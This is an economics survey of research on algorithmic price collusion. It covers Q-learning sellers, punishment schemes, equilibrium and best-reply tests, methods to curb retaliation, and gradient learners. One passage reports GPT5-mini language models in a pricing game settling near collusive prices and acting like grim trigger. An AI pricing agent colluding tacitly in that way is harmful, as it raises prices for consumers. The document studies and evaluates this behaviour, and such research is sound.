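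Removing memory from Calvano and colleagues' sellers also brought profits down almost to the static Nash level. Asker and colleagues' memoryless sellers got stuck at much higher prices, but they never tried prices at random. Calvano and colleagues' sellers did so for a long period, which probably kept the memoryless ones from getting stuck. This random pricing also strengthens the case that the baseline sellers' high prices depend on remembering past prices.

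Lengthening the memory makes a Q-table much larger. With two sellers and a two-period memory, each seller's table would need 759,375 entries, the same number as with four sellers and a one-period memory.

### Whether the sellers reach an equilibrium

Calvano and colleagues compared each seller's final strategy with the best reply to its rival's final strategy, held fixed. If both sellers choose optimally in the states they visit, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection requires optimal choices in all 225 states.

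| Final pattern | Share of runs | Share of these in Nash equilibrium | Average profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | 64% | 67% | 0.86 |
| Two-period cycle | 24% | 29% | 0.85 |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| All runs | 100% | 50.5% | 0.85 |

About half the runs ended in a Nash equilibrium, but very few ended in a subgame perfect one. Calvano and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because the sellers visit most states only through random exploration.

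Sellers that did not choose the best price usually came close, often picking the price just above or below it. On average, a seller gave up 0.2 percent of its discounted profit in the states that it visited and 1.8 percent across all states. If a rival always charged 1.78, a seller charging the same price could earn about 10 percent more in every period by undercutting it at 1.62. The loss in visited states was only 0.2 percent, so the rival's reactions would wipe out almost all of that gain.

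Nash equilibrium was much rarer when exploration ended quickly, although the average loss did not exceed 1.2 percent at any of the 10,000 settings. When a third seller entered and left the market at random, fewer than 10 percent of runs ended in equilibrium, punishments were mild, and undercutting was often profitable.

### The impulse-response test

The equilibrium test shows whether undercutting is profitable, but not how the rival reacts to it. To measure that reaction, Calvano and colleagues used an impulse-response test. They froze both sellers' strategies at the end of a run, forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies.

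When one seller was forced to cut its price to the level that maximised its short-run profit, its rival lowered its own price in the next period. The first seller also kept its price low, and both prices then climbed back to their original level, which usually took five to seven periods. The cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit in more than 95 percent of cases.

The next table covers runs in which both sellers had settled on 1.78, the most common shared price. The losses are shares of the undercutter's discounted profit.

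| Forced price | Undercutter's next price | Average loss | Share of cuts that lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | About 1.56 | 4% | 99% |
| 1.58 | About 1.55 | 3% | 96% |
| 1.74 | About 1.55 | 3% | 98% |

The rival's next price was about 1.54 in all three cases. These losses are large compared with the gain from deviating, because a 10 percent gain in one period is worth only about 0.5 percent of the discounted total.

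Calvano and colleagues call this pattern a reward-punishment scheme, and some of their best evidence comes from the smallest cut. After one seller lowered its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers dropped to about 1.55. If they were only drifting back to their usual prices after a disturbance, there would be no reason for prices to fall further first. The undercutter also appears to have learned to expect retaliation, since it cut its price again even though its rival had still been charging 1.78 in the previous period.

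Across the learning settings, the strength of the reaction, measured by the size of the rival's price cut, had a correlation of 0.76 with the profit index. This supports the punishment interpretation but does not establish it, because settings that allow better learning could produce both higher profits and stronger reactions.

The punishment was fairly mild, and prices stayed well above the static Nash level. By Dorner's standard it would not count as costly retaliation. If the undercutter charges 1.55, a rival would maximize its profit for that period by charging about 1.51, so a rival charging 1.54 has not cut its price below the short-run optimum. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute that such reactions keep prices high.

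None of the sellers learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to random exploration, which only strategies that restart cooperation could survive. In 92 percent of runs, the frozen sellers returned to their usual prices from any of the 225 states. They punished joint price cuts much as they punished individual ones, keeping prices low for a period and then raising them again.

### Sellers that take turns

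Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) simulated two Q-learners that took turns setting prices, so each price stayed fixed for two periods. The design follows Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's 1988 model. The products are identical, production is free, and buyers purchase $1-p$ units from the cheaper seller, where $p$ is that seller's price. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the sales equally. In the main experiment, the sellers chose from seven evenly spaced prices from 0 to 1.

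A seller that takes turns can punish an undercut without remembering past prices, because the rival's low price is still in force when it chooses its own. The state in Klein's experiment is therefore just the rival's current price, $s$, and each Q-table has only 49 entries. After charging $p$ for two periods, a seller revises its estimate as follows:

$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi(p,s)+\delta\,\pi(p,s')+\delta^2\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right].$$

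Here $\pi$ is the seller's profit and $s'$ is the rival's new price. The formula adds the profit before the rival's move, the profit after it, and the value of the seller's next turn.

Joint profit is highest when both sellers charge 1/2 and earn 0.125 each per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1/3 raises its profit to 0.222 until the rival moves. Klein's competitive benchmark is a cycle in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one raises its price again. With seven possible prices, each seller earns about 0.061 per period in this cycle. Klein did not use the static Nash price as the benchmark because it is not subgame perfect when patient sellers take turns.

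Klein ran the experiment 1,000 times, for 500,000 periods each, with a discount factor of 0.95. In 667 runs, the sellers reached a Nash equilibrium with a constant price and profits above the benchmark. In 241 of these, they earned the maximum joint profit. Klein then forced one seller to undercut in those 241 runs, and that seller lost more in the resulting price war than it had gained by undercutting.

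Prices averaged across runs appeared to recover gradually after the price war. In each run, they jumped straight back to the monopoly level, but the average looked smooth because the jumps came at different times. Calvano and colleagues checked for a similar distortion by examining how the responses varied between runs. They also traced individual strategies, and in the example they show, prices did climb back in several steps.

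With 25 prices instead of seven, hardly any runs ended in a Nash equilibrium. Most ended in a cycle in which prices fell in small steps and then jumped back up, similar to the Edgeworth cycles that economists have observed in petrol markets. In Maskin and Tirole's theory, sellers randomise over who raises the price first, but Q-learners cannot learn to randomise, so the same seller raised its price first every time. That seller lost sales whenever it did so, and it could have earned more with a different strategy. Its rival kept undercutting and earned about as much as under full collusion, or more.

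With 25 prices, one seller was usually exploiting the other's mistake, but average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, so on that measure alone the sellers would still appear to be colluding successfully. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda (2026) simulates turn-taking sellers with equal and unequal memories. He criticises the reliance on averages, arguing that average prices and profits hide the variety of final prices and cycles.

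When Klein added each seller's own last price to its memory, average profits rose moderately, but the sellers took longer to learn and reached a Nash equilibrium less often.

### Booms and slumps

In the experiments described so far, sellers face the same demand in every period. Calvano and colleagues also tried random demand shocks that sellers could not see, and the profit index fell only from 0.85 to between 0.70 and 0.80. Shocks that sellers can see pose a different problem, because undercutting is most tempting when demand is high.

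Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner analysed this problem in 1986. Suppose that two sellers have no costs, the cheaper one makes all the sales, and booms and slumps are equally likely. Buyers purchase $6-p$ units in a boom and $4-p$ in a slump, so the monopoly prices are 3 and 2. If the sellers share the market at these prices, each earns 4.5 in a boom and 2 in a slump, or 3.25 on average. Undercutting slightly in a boom nearly doubles a seller's profit, for a gain of 4.5. If the punishment is a permanent price war with no profits, the monopoly prices hold only if

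$$4.5\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times3.25,$$

which requires a discount factor of at least 0.58. At 0.55, the sellers have to make undercutting less tempting by lowering the boom price to about 1.35. They can still charge 2 in a slump, so prices are now lower when demand is higher.

Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, tested Q-learners in a market where sellers see the current level of demand before they set prices. The sellers also remember past prices, which lets them detect and punish undercutting. They know the probability of each demand level and use it in their updates, so they start with more information than Calvano and colleagues' sellers.

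In the May 2025 draft, sellers with a medium discount factor usually behaved as Rotemberg and Saloner predict, lowering prices in booms and raising them in slumps. Patient sellers charged the same high price at every level of demand, although the theory predicts that they will charge more in a boom. Ye attributes this difference to the learners' memory, which included past prices but not past demand. Adding past demand changed the usual pricing pattern, but the sellers still colluded.

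Prices fell in booms and rose in slumps only when both sellers could observe the demand shocks. When only one could, the other treated the informed seller's low prices in booms as undercutting and started a price war, and prices ended up low at every level of demand.

Ye also forced the patient sellers to undercut. In both booms and slumps, every possible price cut lost money on average and had a low probability of being profitable. After a cut, prices stayed low until they reached certain combinations that triggered a quick return to the original level, much like the jumps in Klein's runs.

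When the sellers could see the demand shocks, they earned lower profits and consumers were better off than when they could not. Regulators have worried about the opposite effect in, for example, the US rental market, where many landlords get recommended rents from RealPage, a software company that estimates demand from its clients' private data. Ye's result suggests that a ban on sharing such data might not lower prices, although two Q-learners selling identical products are a very simplified model of a rental market.

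### How long learning takes

Calvano and colleagues' sellers took between about 400,000 and several million periods to settle, depending on how long they explored. The average was 850,000 in the middle of the range of settings. That many periods would last about 2,300 years if sellers changed their prices daily, 97 years if they did so hourly, and about eight years if they did so every five minutes. To settle within days, they would have to change prices every second or so.

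A discount factor of 0.95 per period makes these timescales even harder to justify, because all profits after period 200 together carry less than 0.004 percent of the total weight. A seller that valued the future this way would have no reason to experiment for hundreds of thousands of periods. *Artificial Collusion* likewise concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective.

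Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the timescale is an open issue, but note that profits begin to rise long before the strategies settle. Firms could also train their software in a simulated market first, where a whole run takes a few seconds of computing time. It is unclear how much of this training would carry over, because sellers trained with one rival lost most of their extra profit when they were first paired with another. Algorithms that apply what they learn about one price to similar prices could also shorten the process.

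## Does the learned response deter deviation?

A punishment scheme in Friedman's and Abreu's sense must make every departure from the agreed path unprofitable, including those that last many periods, and must be worth carrying out. Calvano and colleagues concluded from their impulse-response test that punishment kept prices high, but the test forced a price cut for one period, which checks only part of the first requirement.

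### One cut or a whole plan

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same simulated market, for two million periods each, and then froze their policies. The average collusion index in prices was 0.668. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 98 percent of pairs both sellers then returned to their earlier prices or price cycle. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, the seller that cut its price gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards, for a net loss of about 3 percent of its discounted profit.

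They then calculated each seller's most profitable plan against a frozen rival. Because the rival reacts only to the last pair of prices, the plan can be calculated exactly over 225 states. It can depart from the usual prices as often and for as long as is profitable. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average and by 93.7 percent at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already using a best reply, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

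An invented example shows how a price cut can lose money if the seller then returns to its learned strategy, but gain as part of a longer plan. Suppose sellers A and B both charge 1.78 and earn 0.322 per period. A cuts its price to 1.62 and earns 0.354, and B responds by dropping to 1.54. In the impulse-response test, A then returns to its learned strategy, which keeps both prices low for several periods. Someone who could read B's table would instead look for a more profitable sequence of prices. For example, there might be a price A can charge in the second period that leads B to raise its price to 1.93 and keep it there as long as A charges 1.66. A would earn about 0.25 in the second period and 0.41 in every later one, so its discounted profit would be 25 percent higher than if it had never cut its price.

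Something like this probably happens in at least some of the pairs. If a rival charged 1.78 forever, undercutting it would add only about 10 percent to a seller's profit, so a lack of retaliation alone can't easily explain the average gain of 17.5 percent. Some of the best plans probably move the rival into states where its table sets an even higher price.

Game theorists often check only one-period deviations because of the one-shot deviation principle. Under this principle, if no player can gain, after any possible history, by deviating once and then returning to its strategy, then no player can gain from a longer deviation either. But the impulse-response test covers only deviations from the prices that the sellers normally charge, not deviations after every history, and Calvano and colleagues found that very few pairs choose optimally in all 225 states.

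The 17.5 percent measures how far the pairs are from equilibrium. A firm could not expect to earn it in practice, because the firm would need to know the rival's whole table, and a rival that was still learning would adapt.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also departed from the original training by stopping after a fixed number of periods and restarting play from random prices every 10,000 periods. They therefore trained five more pairs without restarts, using the original stopping rule. The one-period cut lost money in all five, and the best plan gained 10.4 percent on average. So longer training may shrink the gap, though five pairs are too few to say by how much. They limit their conclusions to Q-learners with tables, one demand function, one price grid and a discount factor of 0.95.

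### The same price pattern without an equilibrium

In *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel had already shown that the pattern of cut, retaliation and recovery does not imply an equilibrium. Their example works in the two-price running game:

| | After HH | After HL | After LH | After LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller A** | H | H | L | H |
| **Seller B** | H | L | H | H |

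Both sellers start with high prices, and an experimenter forces A to charge a low price for one week. The next week, B charges a low price because A undercut it, and A stays low because its table prescribes a low price after LH (its own price low, B's high). Then both return to the high price. At $\delta=0.9$, the cut reduces A's total from 40 to 38.3, as it would between two Pavlov players.

But A never retaliates. B could charge the low price every week and earn 50 instead of 40. A test that forced B to cut its price would reveal this, so the example mainly supports testing more kinds of deviation, including permanent ones.

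*Artificial Collusion* checks all 256 pairs of strategies in a two-price version of Calvano and colleagues' market. The only equilibria are the three that Usui and Ueda found. In 1,000 simulated runs of Q-learning, 41 percent ended with two Pavlov players, 2.4 percent with two grim triggers and 3.6 percent with permanent defection. The remaining 53 percent did not end in an equilibrium. Both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. The Pavlov and grim-trigger pairs account for at most 43 of those 75 percentage points, and the rest came from pairs in which at least one seller could have done better by changing strategy.

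Another objection in the paper is that Calvano and colleagues mostly reported averages, which could hide many runs with a different pattern. The later audit's pair-by-pair counts show that the rival cut its price in 99 percent of pairs in the 15-price market, which largely answers the objection for that market.

### Retaliation against price rises

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars, just as price cuts do. One might not expect this if the reaction exists to discourage undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed the finding in their own pairs. When they forced one seller up to the monopoly price, the rival cut its price from about 1.78 to 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and then both sellers returned to their earlier prices.

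They trace the similarity to the structure of the frozen strategies. Two frozen strategies turn each pair of prices into exactly one next pair, so play must eventually settle on a constant pair of prices or a repeating cycle, called an attractor. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs there was only one attractor, and play reached it from all 225 states. Any disturbance would therefore end in a return to the usual prices, whether it was a cut, a rise or an accident. To see how much of this was due to training, they ran the same test on tables filled with random numbers:

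| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states that lead to the largest attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Return to the earlier prices after a forced change | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Prices usually recover even with random tables, so recovery is weak evidence of a punishment scheme, but it is not evidence against one. Two Pavlov players in the running game also return to high prices from every state, and each goes low after any week of unequal prices, whichever seller caused the difference. Yet at $\delta=0.9$ Pavlov deters every deviation and is subgame perfect. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the single attractor their pivotal test, but the best-reply calculation is stronger evidence, because two Pavlov players would pass it and nearly all the trained pairs failed.

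Two of their other tests have a similar weakness. They compared each seller's reactions with the most profitable one-period reply to the rival's last price and found a weak relationship, with an average rank correlation of 0.18. But a punishment need not be the most profitable reply in the short run. They also matched each frozen seller with a program that played grim trigger, starting at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the sellers undercut it and ended the cooperation for good. This shows that the sellers have no general rule for dealing with an opponent that punishes. It is weaker evidence on whether their training partners deterred them, because a frozen seller may undercut a new opponent by going back to the price it learned with the old one.

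The architecture did not prevent the sellers from learning a real punishment rule, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand into tables of the same size. One lowered the price for as long as the rival undercut it and then ended the punishment. The other was grim trigger, which used the seller's own low price in the last period as a sign that the punishment had begun.

Epivent and Lambin also found sellers that settled on outcomes worse than the static Nash equilibrium and punished departures from them. They note that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. In Calvano and colleagues' market, for instance, a rival that always charges the lowest available price limits a seller to about 0.204 per period, below the static Nash profit of 0.223. Patient sellers could therefore use punishment to hold each other to a profit between the two. Human cartels have no reason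 to do this, so even a working punishment scheme may sustain an outcome that neither seller would have chosen.

### Matching sellers with strangers

If a seller has learned a general strategy for colluding, the strategy should also work with a new partner. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this with 20 prices and several cost levels. With their training partners, the sellers reached an average profit index between 0.70 and 0.87. The researchers then fixed the sellers' strategies and matched them with partners from other training runs that differed only in their random numbers. Average profits fell to the static Nash level and did not rise when the sellers played for longer.

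Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matches, and the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the two sellers had learned the same price with their former partners. The sellers lacked a shared way of returning to that price from other states.

Calvano and colleagues also paired algorithms that had not trained together, but let them continue learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that the profit index dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. The initial drop is about the same size as in the frozen test, where the price index of 0.134 would correspond to a profit index of about 21 percent if both sellers charged the same price.

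Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that sellers who kept updating their Q-values could regain fairly high profits even without exploring, but only after many periods. They describe the problem as overfitting, meaning that each seller has adapted to the particular strategy of one rival. In one of their examples, two pairs had settled on the same high price, but one pair would return to it from any state while the other could end up at several different outcomes.

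These tests show that the sellers have learned to collude with one particular partner, not that punishment was missing. At $\delta=0.9$, two grim-trigger players deter each other from deviating, and so do two Pavlov players. A grim-trigger player matched with a Pavlov player also cooperates if both charged the high price last week. But from each of the other three states, the grim-trigger player charges the low price forever, the Pavlov player alternates between high and low, and the two never charge the high price together again. An equilibrium strategy only has to be a best reply to the partner's strategy, so it need not work well with a different partner.

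In one version of Eschenbaum and colleagues' experiment, prices stayed high when sellers were paired with new rivals. Each seller could see its own last price but not its rival's. Training still produced high profits at the higher cost levels, and sellers whose strategies were then frozen earned almost the same against rivals they had not trained with. These sellers could not have punished a rival for undercutting them, because they could not see the rival's price.

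*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) explains how such sellers can still appear to use punishment. Algorithms can learn reward-punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions, and self-punishment keeps the high prices stable. After a forced cut, a seller's own table may lead it to set poor prices for several periods, so the one-period test records a loss even though the rival did nothing. A seller that ignored its own table could undercut such a rival forever. A ban on software that reacts to rivals' prices would therefore not necessarily prevent such high prices.

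### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues responded to Asker and colleagues, whose stateless sellers had become stuck at high prices. They argued that the results differed because Asker and colleagues' sellers explored mechanically, as a result of inflated starting values, while the sellers in their own market explored at random. They maintained that sellers who explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. The published version (2023) calls high prices "spurious" in markets where collusion is impossible by design or cannot be an equilibrium, for example because the sellers have no memory.

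The strongest evidence for genuine collusion is that high profits in the original experiment depended on the sellers' memory and their patience, meaning how much they valued future profits. If the sellers had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, high prices would have no obvious reason to depend on patience.

This distinction, however, leaves out markets that allow a collusive equilibrium the sellers have not reached. Nearly all the pairs in the audit are in this position. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the deterrence as incomplete, because it is genuine against a one-period price cut but spurious against the best deviation plan. In their account, sellers keep prices high only because they fail to recognise that this plan is profitable.

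*Artificial Collusion* reports a related diagnosis by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who criticised the use of one-period price cuts as evidence and suggested that "seemingly collusive outcomes" result partly from insufficient exploration. That would explain why the sellers overlook profitable plans. But it cannot explain high prices by itself, because longer exploration in Calvano and colleagues' simulations raised profits over much of the range tested and made Nash equilibrium more common. Sellers that explore more also learn more about how their rivals react, which can strengthen collusion as well as reveal profitable ways to deviate.

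### Correct beliefs about a narrow path

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the frozen pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's strategy is a best reply to what it believes the other would do, but unlike in a Nash equilibrium, those beliefs only have to be correct about situations that actually arise. A player can stay wrong about other situations indefinitely, because it never experiences anything that contradicts its beliefs.

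In a simple case from Usui and Ueda, a learner kept cooperating with grim trigger at a discount factor of 0.2. Experience supported its estimate of the high price's value, but it greatly underestimated the value of the low price and never tried that price again.

In the pricing market, a seller's beliefs are its Q-values. As exploration declines, play narrows to a few states around the usual prices. The seller keeps updating the Q-values for these states, so they track the rival's current behaviour. The Q-values for other states may still reflect their starting values or a few visits made when the rival behaved differently.

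Epsilon-greedy exploration may also explain why the rival's reaction deters brief price cuts much better than longer planned deviations. Late in training, a typical experiment is one random price followed by a return to the learned strategy, which is what the impulse-response test imposes. When $\varepsilon$ has fallen to 1 percent, a seller that has just experimented has only a 1 percent chance of experimenting again in the next period. The sellers have therefore tried many isolated price cuts and have learned that such cuts lose money. Q-learning can assemble a longer plan from separate experiences, but only if it visits the states in between often enough to value them correctly.

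On this account, retaliation helps keep prices high because it makes isolated price cuts unprofitable. That would also explain why patience matters, since a very impatient seller would gain from an isolated cut and would soon learn this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put more emphasis on the other part of the account, that sellers do not try profitable deviations. They offer self-confirming equilibrium as an interpretation but have not proved that the pairs satisfy its definition.

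They also tested the prediction that a finer price grid weakens coordination, because it creates more states and the same amount of exploration covers them less well. With training held at two million periods, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. But the sellers with 100 or 200 prices may simply have learned hardly anything. With 200 prices, each table has eight million entries, so two million periods of play cannot update most of them. In Calvano and colleagues' design, the starting Q-values favour the best reply to a rival that chooses prices at random, which is a price of about 1.58 according to *Artificial Collusion*. If the audit used the same starting values, sellers who had learned nothing would both charge about 1.58, which gives a price index of 0.24.

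### Policies that withstand a best reply

Some trained policies do much better than others against an opponent that plays a best reply to them. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and graded each of the 1,000 policies by what it earned with its training partner and what it earned against a best reply. They called a policy "robustly colluding" if it was in the top third on both measures. Against such a policy, even an opponent that knows the whole policy does best by keeping prices fairly high. The grade is relative, so the experiment does not show that a third of policies would pass a fixed test of deterrence.

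The same study found no evidence of credible threats among its trained pairs, but a policy can be robust without one. Tit-for-tat, for example, deters a patient opponent from undercutting even though it is not subgame perfect. A program whose policy is fixed will punish a deviation even when punishing is not worthwhile, so deviating remains unprofitable. Whether punishing is worthwhile matters only if the program can still change its policy.

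Prices can stay high even when the gain from deviating is large. The best reply to a trained policy may raise one seller's profit by 17.5 percent while both prices stay well above the static Nash level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured the deviating seller's gain, and Luo and colleagues assessed what was left for the other seller, so their findings can both be true.

Luo and colleagues mainly studied whether firms would choose such software. They treated the choice as a game of its own, which they call a meta-game. Each firm picks a type of trained policy and a learning rate. The programs then play against partners they have not trained with, and the firm receives the average profit. The main games lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. An equilibrium of the meta-game is a pair of choices that neither firm wants to change.

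When both sellers had a cost of 1, in one equilibrium both chose a policy that had colluded with its previous partner but was easy to exploit, and paired it with a high learning rate of 0.5. Their profit index was about 0.70. Another equilibrium mixed this choice with robust policies and reached about 0.50. Learning during play therefore restored, within months of simulated trading, much of the collusion that Eschenbaum and colleagues had seen lost when policies that had not trained together were matched and no longer learned.

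The result depends on the market and on the programs' starting Q-values. Collusion weakened when the game was shorter, or when Luo and colleagues scaled down those values, which corresponds to expecting less cooperation. It also weakened when both sellers' costs fell to 0.8. When one seller had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion no longer persisted, and the low-cost seller chose a competitive policy. Calvano and colleagues found high profits with even more unequal costs, but their sellers all used the same learning settings and could not choose different software.

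An upper confidence bound algorithm with memory of the last prices colluded more than Q-learning did, but its policies were also easier to exploit. A Q-learner with random starting values was a best reply to most of these policies, although it did badly against other Q-learners.

### Language models in the meta-game

Luo and colleagues ran a smaller meta-game with two OpenAI language models, GPT5-mini and GPT5-nano, which chose from four prices over 50 rounds. Because a language model does not need training in the market, the researchers instead varied the prompt, which contained a record of earlier play with some opponent and, in some cases, advice on strategy. GPT5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price, so they concentrated on six versions of GPT5-mini.

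With neither advice nor a record of play, GPT5-mini charged the competitive price unless the game began at a collusive price. Two other versions formed equilibria close to full collusion. One had a record of play against a robust Q-learning policy but no advice. The other had a record of play against tit-for-tat and was advised to predict its opponent's strategy and respond to it.

Most versions behaved like grim trigger and did not resume cooperation once it had broken down. The version with the tit-for-tat record was an exception. After a long spell of competition, it kept trying the collusive price against some opponents until cooperation returned. The models' written notes often included words such as "trigger" and "punishment". This is an early result, based on six versions, four prices and short games. It suggests that including past play in a prompt can serve some of the same purpose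 as training a Q-learner.

### Training without retaliation

A more direct test of whether retaliation supports high prices is to remove it during training. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) did this in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* with a method called CURB, which changes the learning rule in two ways.

One change is a penalty on retaliation. The program compares how a seller sets prices after its rival has recently charged a low price with how it sets them after a high price. The measure is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they have no price in common:

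$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_{p}\left|\Pr(p\mid\text{rival low})-\Pr(p\mid\text{rival high})\right|.$$

The distance is 1 for a Pavlov player whose own last price was high, because it prices high if its rival's last price was high and low if its rival's was low. The distance is 0 for a seller that always defects. In every period, the program subtracts this distance, multiplied by a penalty strength $\lambda$, from the seller's profit.

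The other change adds invented experience. Every 100 periods, each seller receives five artificial updates in which it undercuts its rivals and nobody retaliates.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, ordinary Q-learners ended up charging about 1.82, with a profit index of 0.88. With both changes and a penalty of $\lambda=0.2$, they charged 1.473 and 1.475, almost exactly the static Nash price, and the index was 0.003. A stronger penalty of 0.5 also brought the index close to zero with three sellers and in Cournot competition.

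The separate results for each part are more informative about deterrence. The penalty alone lowered the index only partly, and in a forced-cut test with the penalty at 0.5, the rival no longer reacted at all. So some of the high prices depended on retaliation, or at least on whatever the penalty disrupted, and some survived without it. The invented experience alone had almost no effect, apparently because the sellers' own experience outweighed it while rivals still retaliated. Once retaliation was gone, the same invented experience was enough to bring prices down to the competitive level. This is hard to reconcile with the view that high prices persist only because nobody tries to undercut.

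Besides removing retaliation, the penalty may increase exploration. It applies to whatever price the seller charges while its behaviour depends on the rival's, so it lowers the Q-values of regularly used prices and leaves the others unchanged. That could push sellers to try neglected prices, which may explain some of the effect.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if $\lambda$ is large enough, the learning rule cannot settle at a collusive equilibrium that includes retaliation. Their formula requires $\lambda$ to be at least about 1 in this market, with profits measured in units of the monopoly profit. The successful experiments used 0.2 and 0.5, so the theorem does not explain their success. The proof covers only two sellers and does not guarantee competitive prices, which is why the method also needs the invented experience.

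### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Much of the disagreement is about whether a reaction counts as punishment if it makes a brief price cut unprofitable but leaves a longer deviation profitable. Both teams found that the brief cut usually lost money, so the sellers punish deviation if deterring such cuts is enough. Almost none of the audited pairs qualify if punishment must make every deviation unprofitable, as it does in Friedman's and Abreu's theory. The stricter definition is better for claims about equilibrium, but the looser one may be closer to what a firm would notice if its software tried a lower price for a day.

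Calvano and colleagues counted about half of their runs as Nash equilibria, while the audit found one pair in 1,024 in which both sellers were using best replies. In a Nash equilibrium, neither seller can gain by switching to another plan of any length, so the two figures cannot both describe the same kind of pair.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation measured only the gain from changing one price and then returning to the learned strategy. If so, the figures are consistent. At a discount factor of 0.95, the weights on all present and future periods add up to 20, so a plan that improved on the learned strategy by only 0.9 percent of discounted profit at each step would gain about 17.5 percent in total. Calvano and colleagues' average loss across all 225 states was 1.8 percent, which is large enough to allow a total gain of that size.

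If the original calculation allowed for longer plans, the difference must come from training, but the five pairs trained under the original stopping rule are too few to show how. Calculating exact best replies for a thousand such pairs would settle the question, and each requires only a calculation over 225 states.

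## Policy-gradient and deep reinforcement learners

The Q-learners in these price experiments keep a table with a separate estimate for every price in every state. Many newer programs differ in two ways. A policy-gradient learner adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. A deep learner replaces the table with a neural network, which applies what it learns in one state to similar states.

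### Adjusting probabilities

Suppose sellers A and B have no memory and each charge the high price half the time in the running game, so each earns 2.5 on average. After each week, a policy-gradient learner compares its profit with that average. It makes the price it just charged more likely if it earned more than average and less likely if it earned less. If A charges the low price and earns 5, a standard update with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces its probability of charging the high price from 50 to about 47 percent.

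On average, these changes follow the difference between what the two prices earn against B's current behaviour. The low price earns 1 more whatever B does, so A drifts towards it. Spontaneous coupling cannot arise here, because A keeps no outdated Q-value for the price it is not charging.

A neural network calculates its output from the last prices, using a set of weights that all states share. Adjusting the weights after a rival's price of 1.58 therefore also changes the seller's response to 1.62, whereas a Q-table stores and updates the two responses separately. Sharing weights can greatly reduce the experience a seller needs to learn, but an update that improves the response in one state can worsen it in another.

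### Gradient learners in the prisoner's dilemma

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) trained pairs of gradient learners with one-period memory and a discount factor of 0.96. Each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each player received −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, pairs of ordinary gradient learners averaged −1.98, so they defected almost all the time.

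These policies can represent grim trigger and Pavlov, and Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' theorem covers gradient learners that start near such an equilibrium. But Foerster and colleagues' learners started from random policies. The running game shows why that tends to end in defection. Suppose B goes high with the same probability $q$ every week, and A's probability of going high is larger by $r$ after a week in which B went high. At $\delta=0.9$, going high rather than low changes B's discounted profit by

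$$3.6r-1.$$

Charging the high price costs B 1 this week. It also raises the probability that A charges the high price next week by $r$, and A's high price is worth 4 to B, or 3.6 after discounting. So B gains from charging the high price only if $r$ is above 0.28. (In Foerster and colleagues' game, the threshold is 0.52.) A random policy is as likely to punish high prices as to reward them, so $r$ is zero on average, and both learners usually start by moving towards the low price.

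### Anticipating the rival's next update

Reciprocity also costs A money as long as B's policy stays fixed, because A gives up 1 every time it rewards B with a high price. An ordinary gradient learner counts only this cost. Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, also counts the effect on B's next update. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the parameters of the two policies, A changes its own by

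$$\Delta\theta_A=\alpha\left[\frac{\partial V_A}{\partial\theta_A}+\eta\,\frac{\partial V_A}{\partial\theta_B}\,\frac{\partial^2V_B}{\partial\theta_A\,\partial\theta_B}\right].$$

Here $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the expected discounted payoffs, $\alpha$ is A's learning rate and $\eta$ is the learning rate that A assumes for B. The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the extra term, the second derivative measures how A's policy changes B's next step, and $\partial V_A/\partial\theta_B$ measures how that step changes A's payoff.

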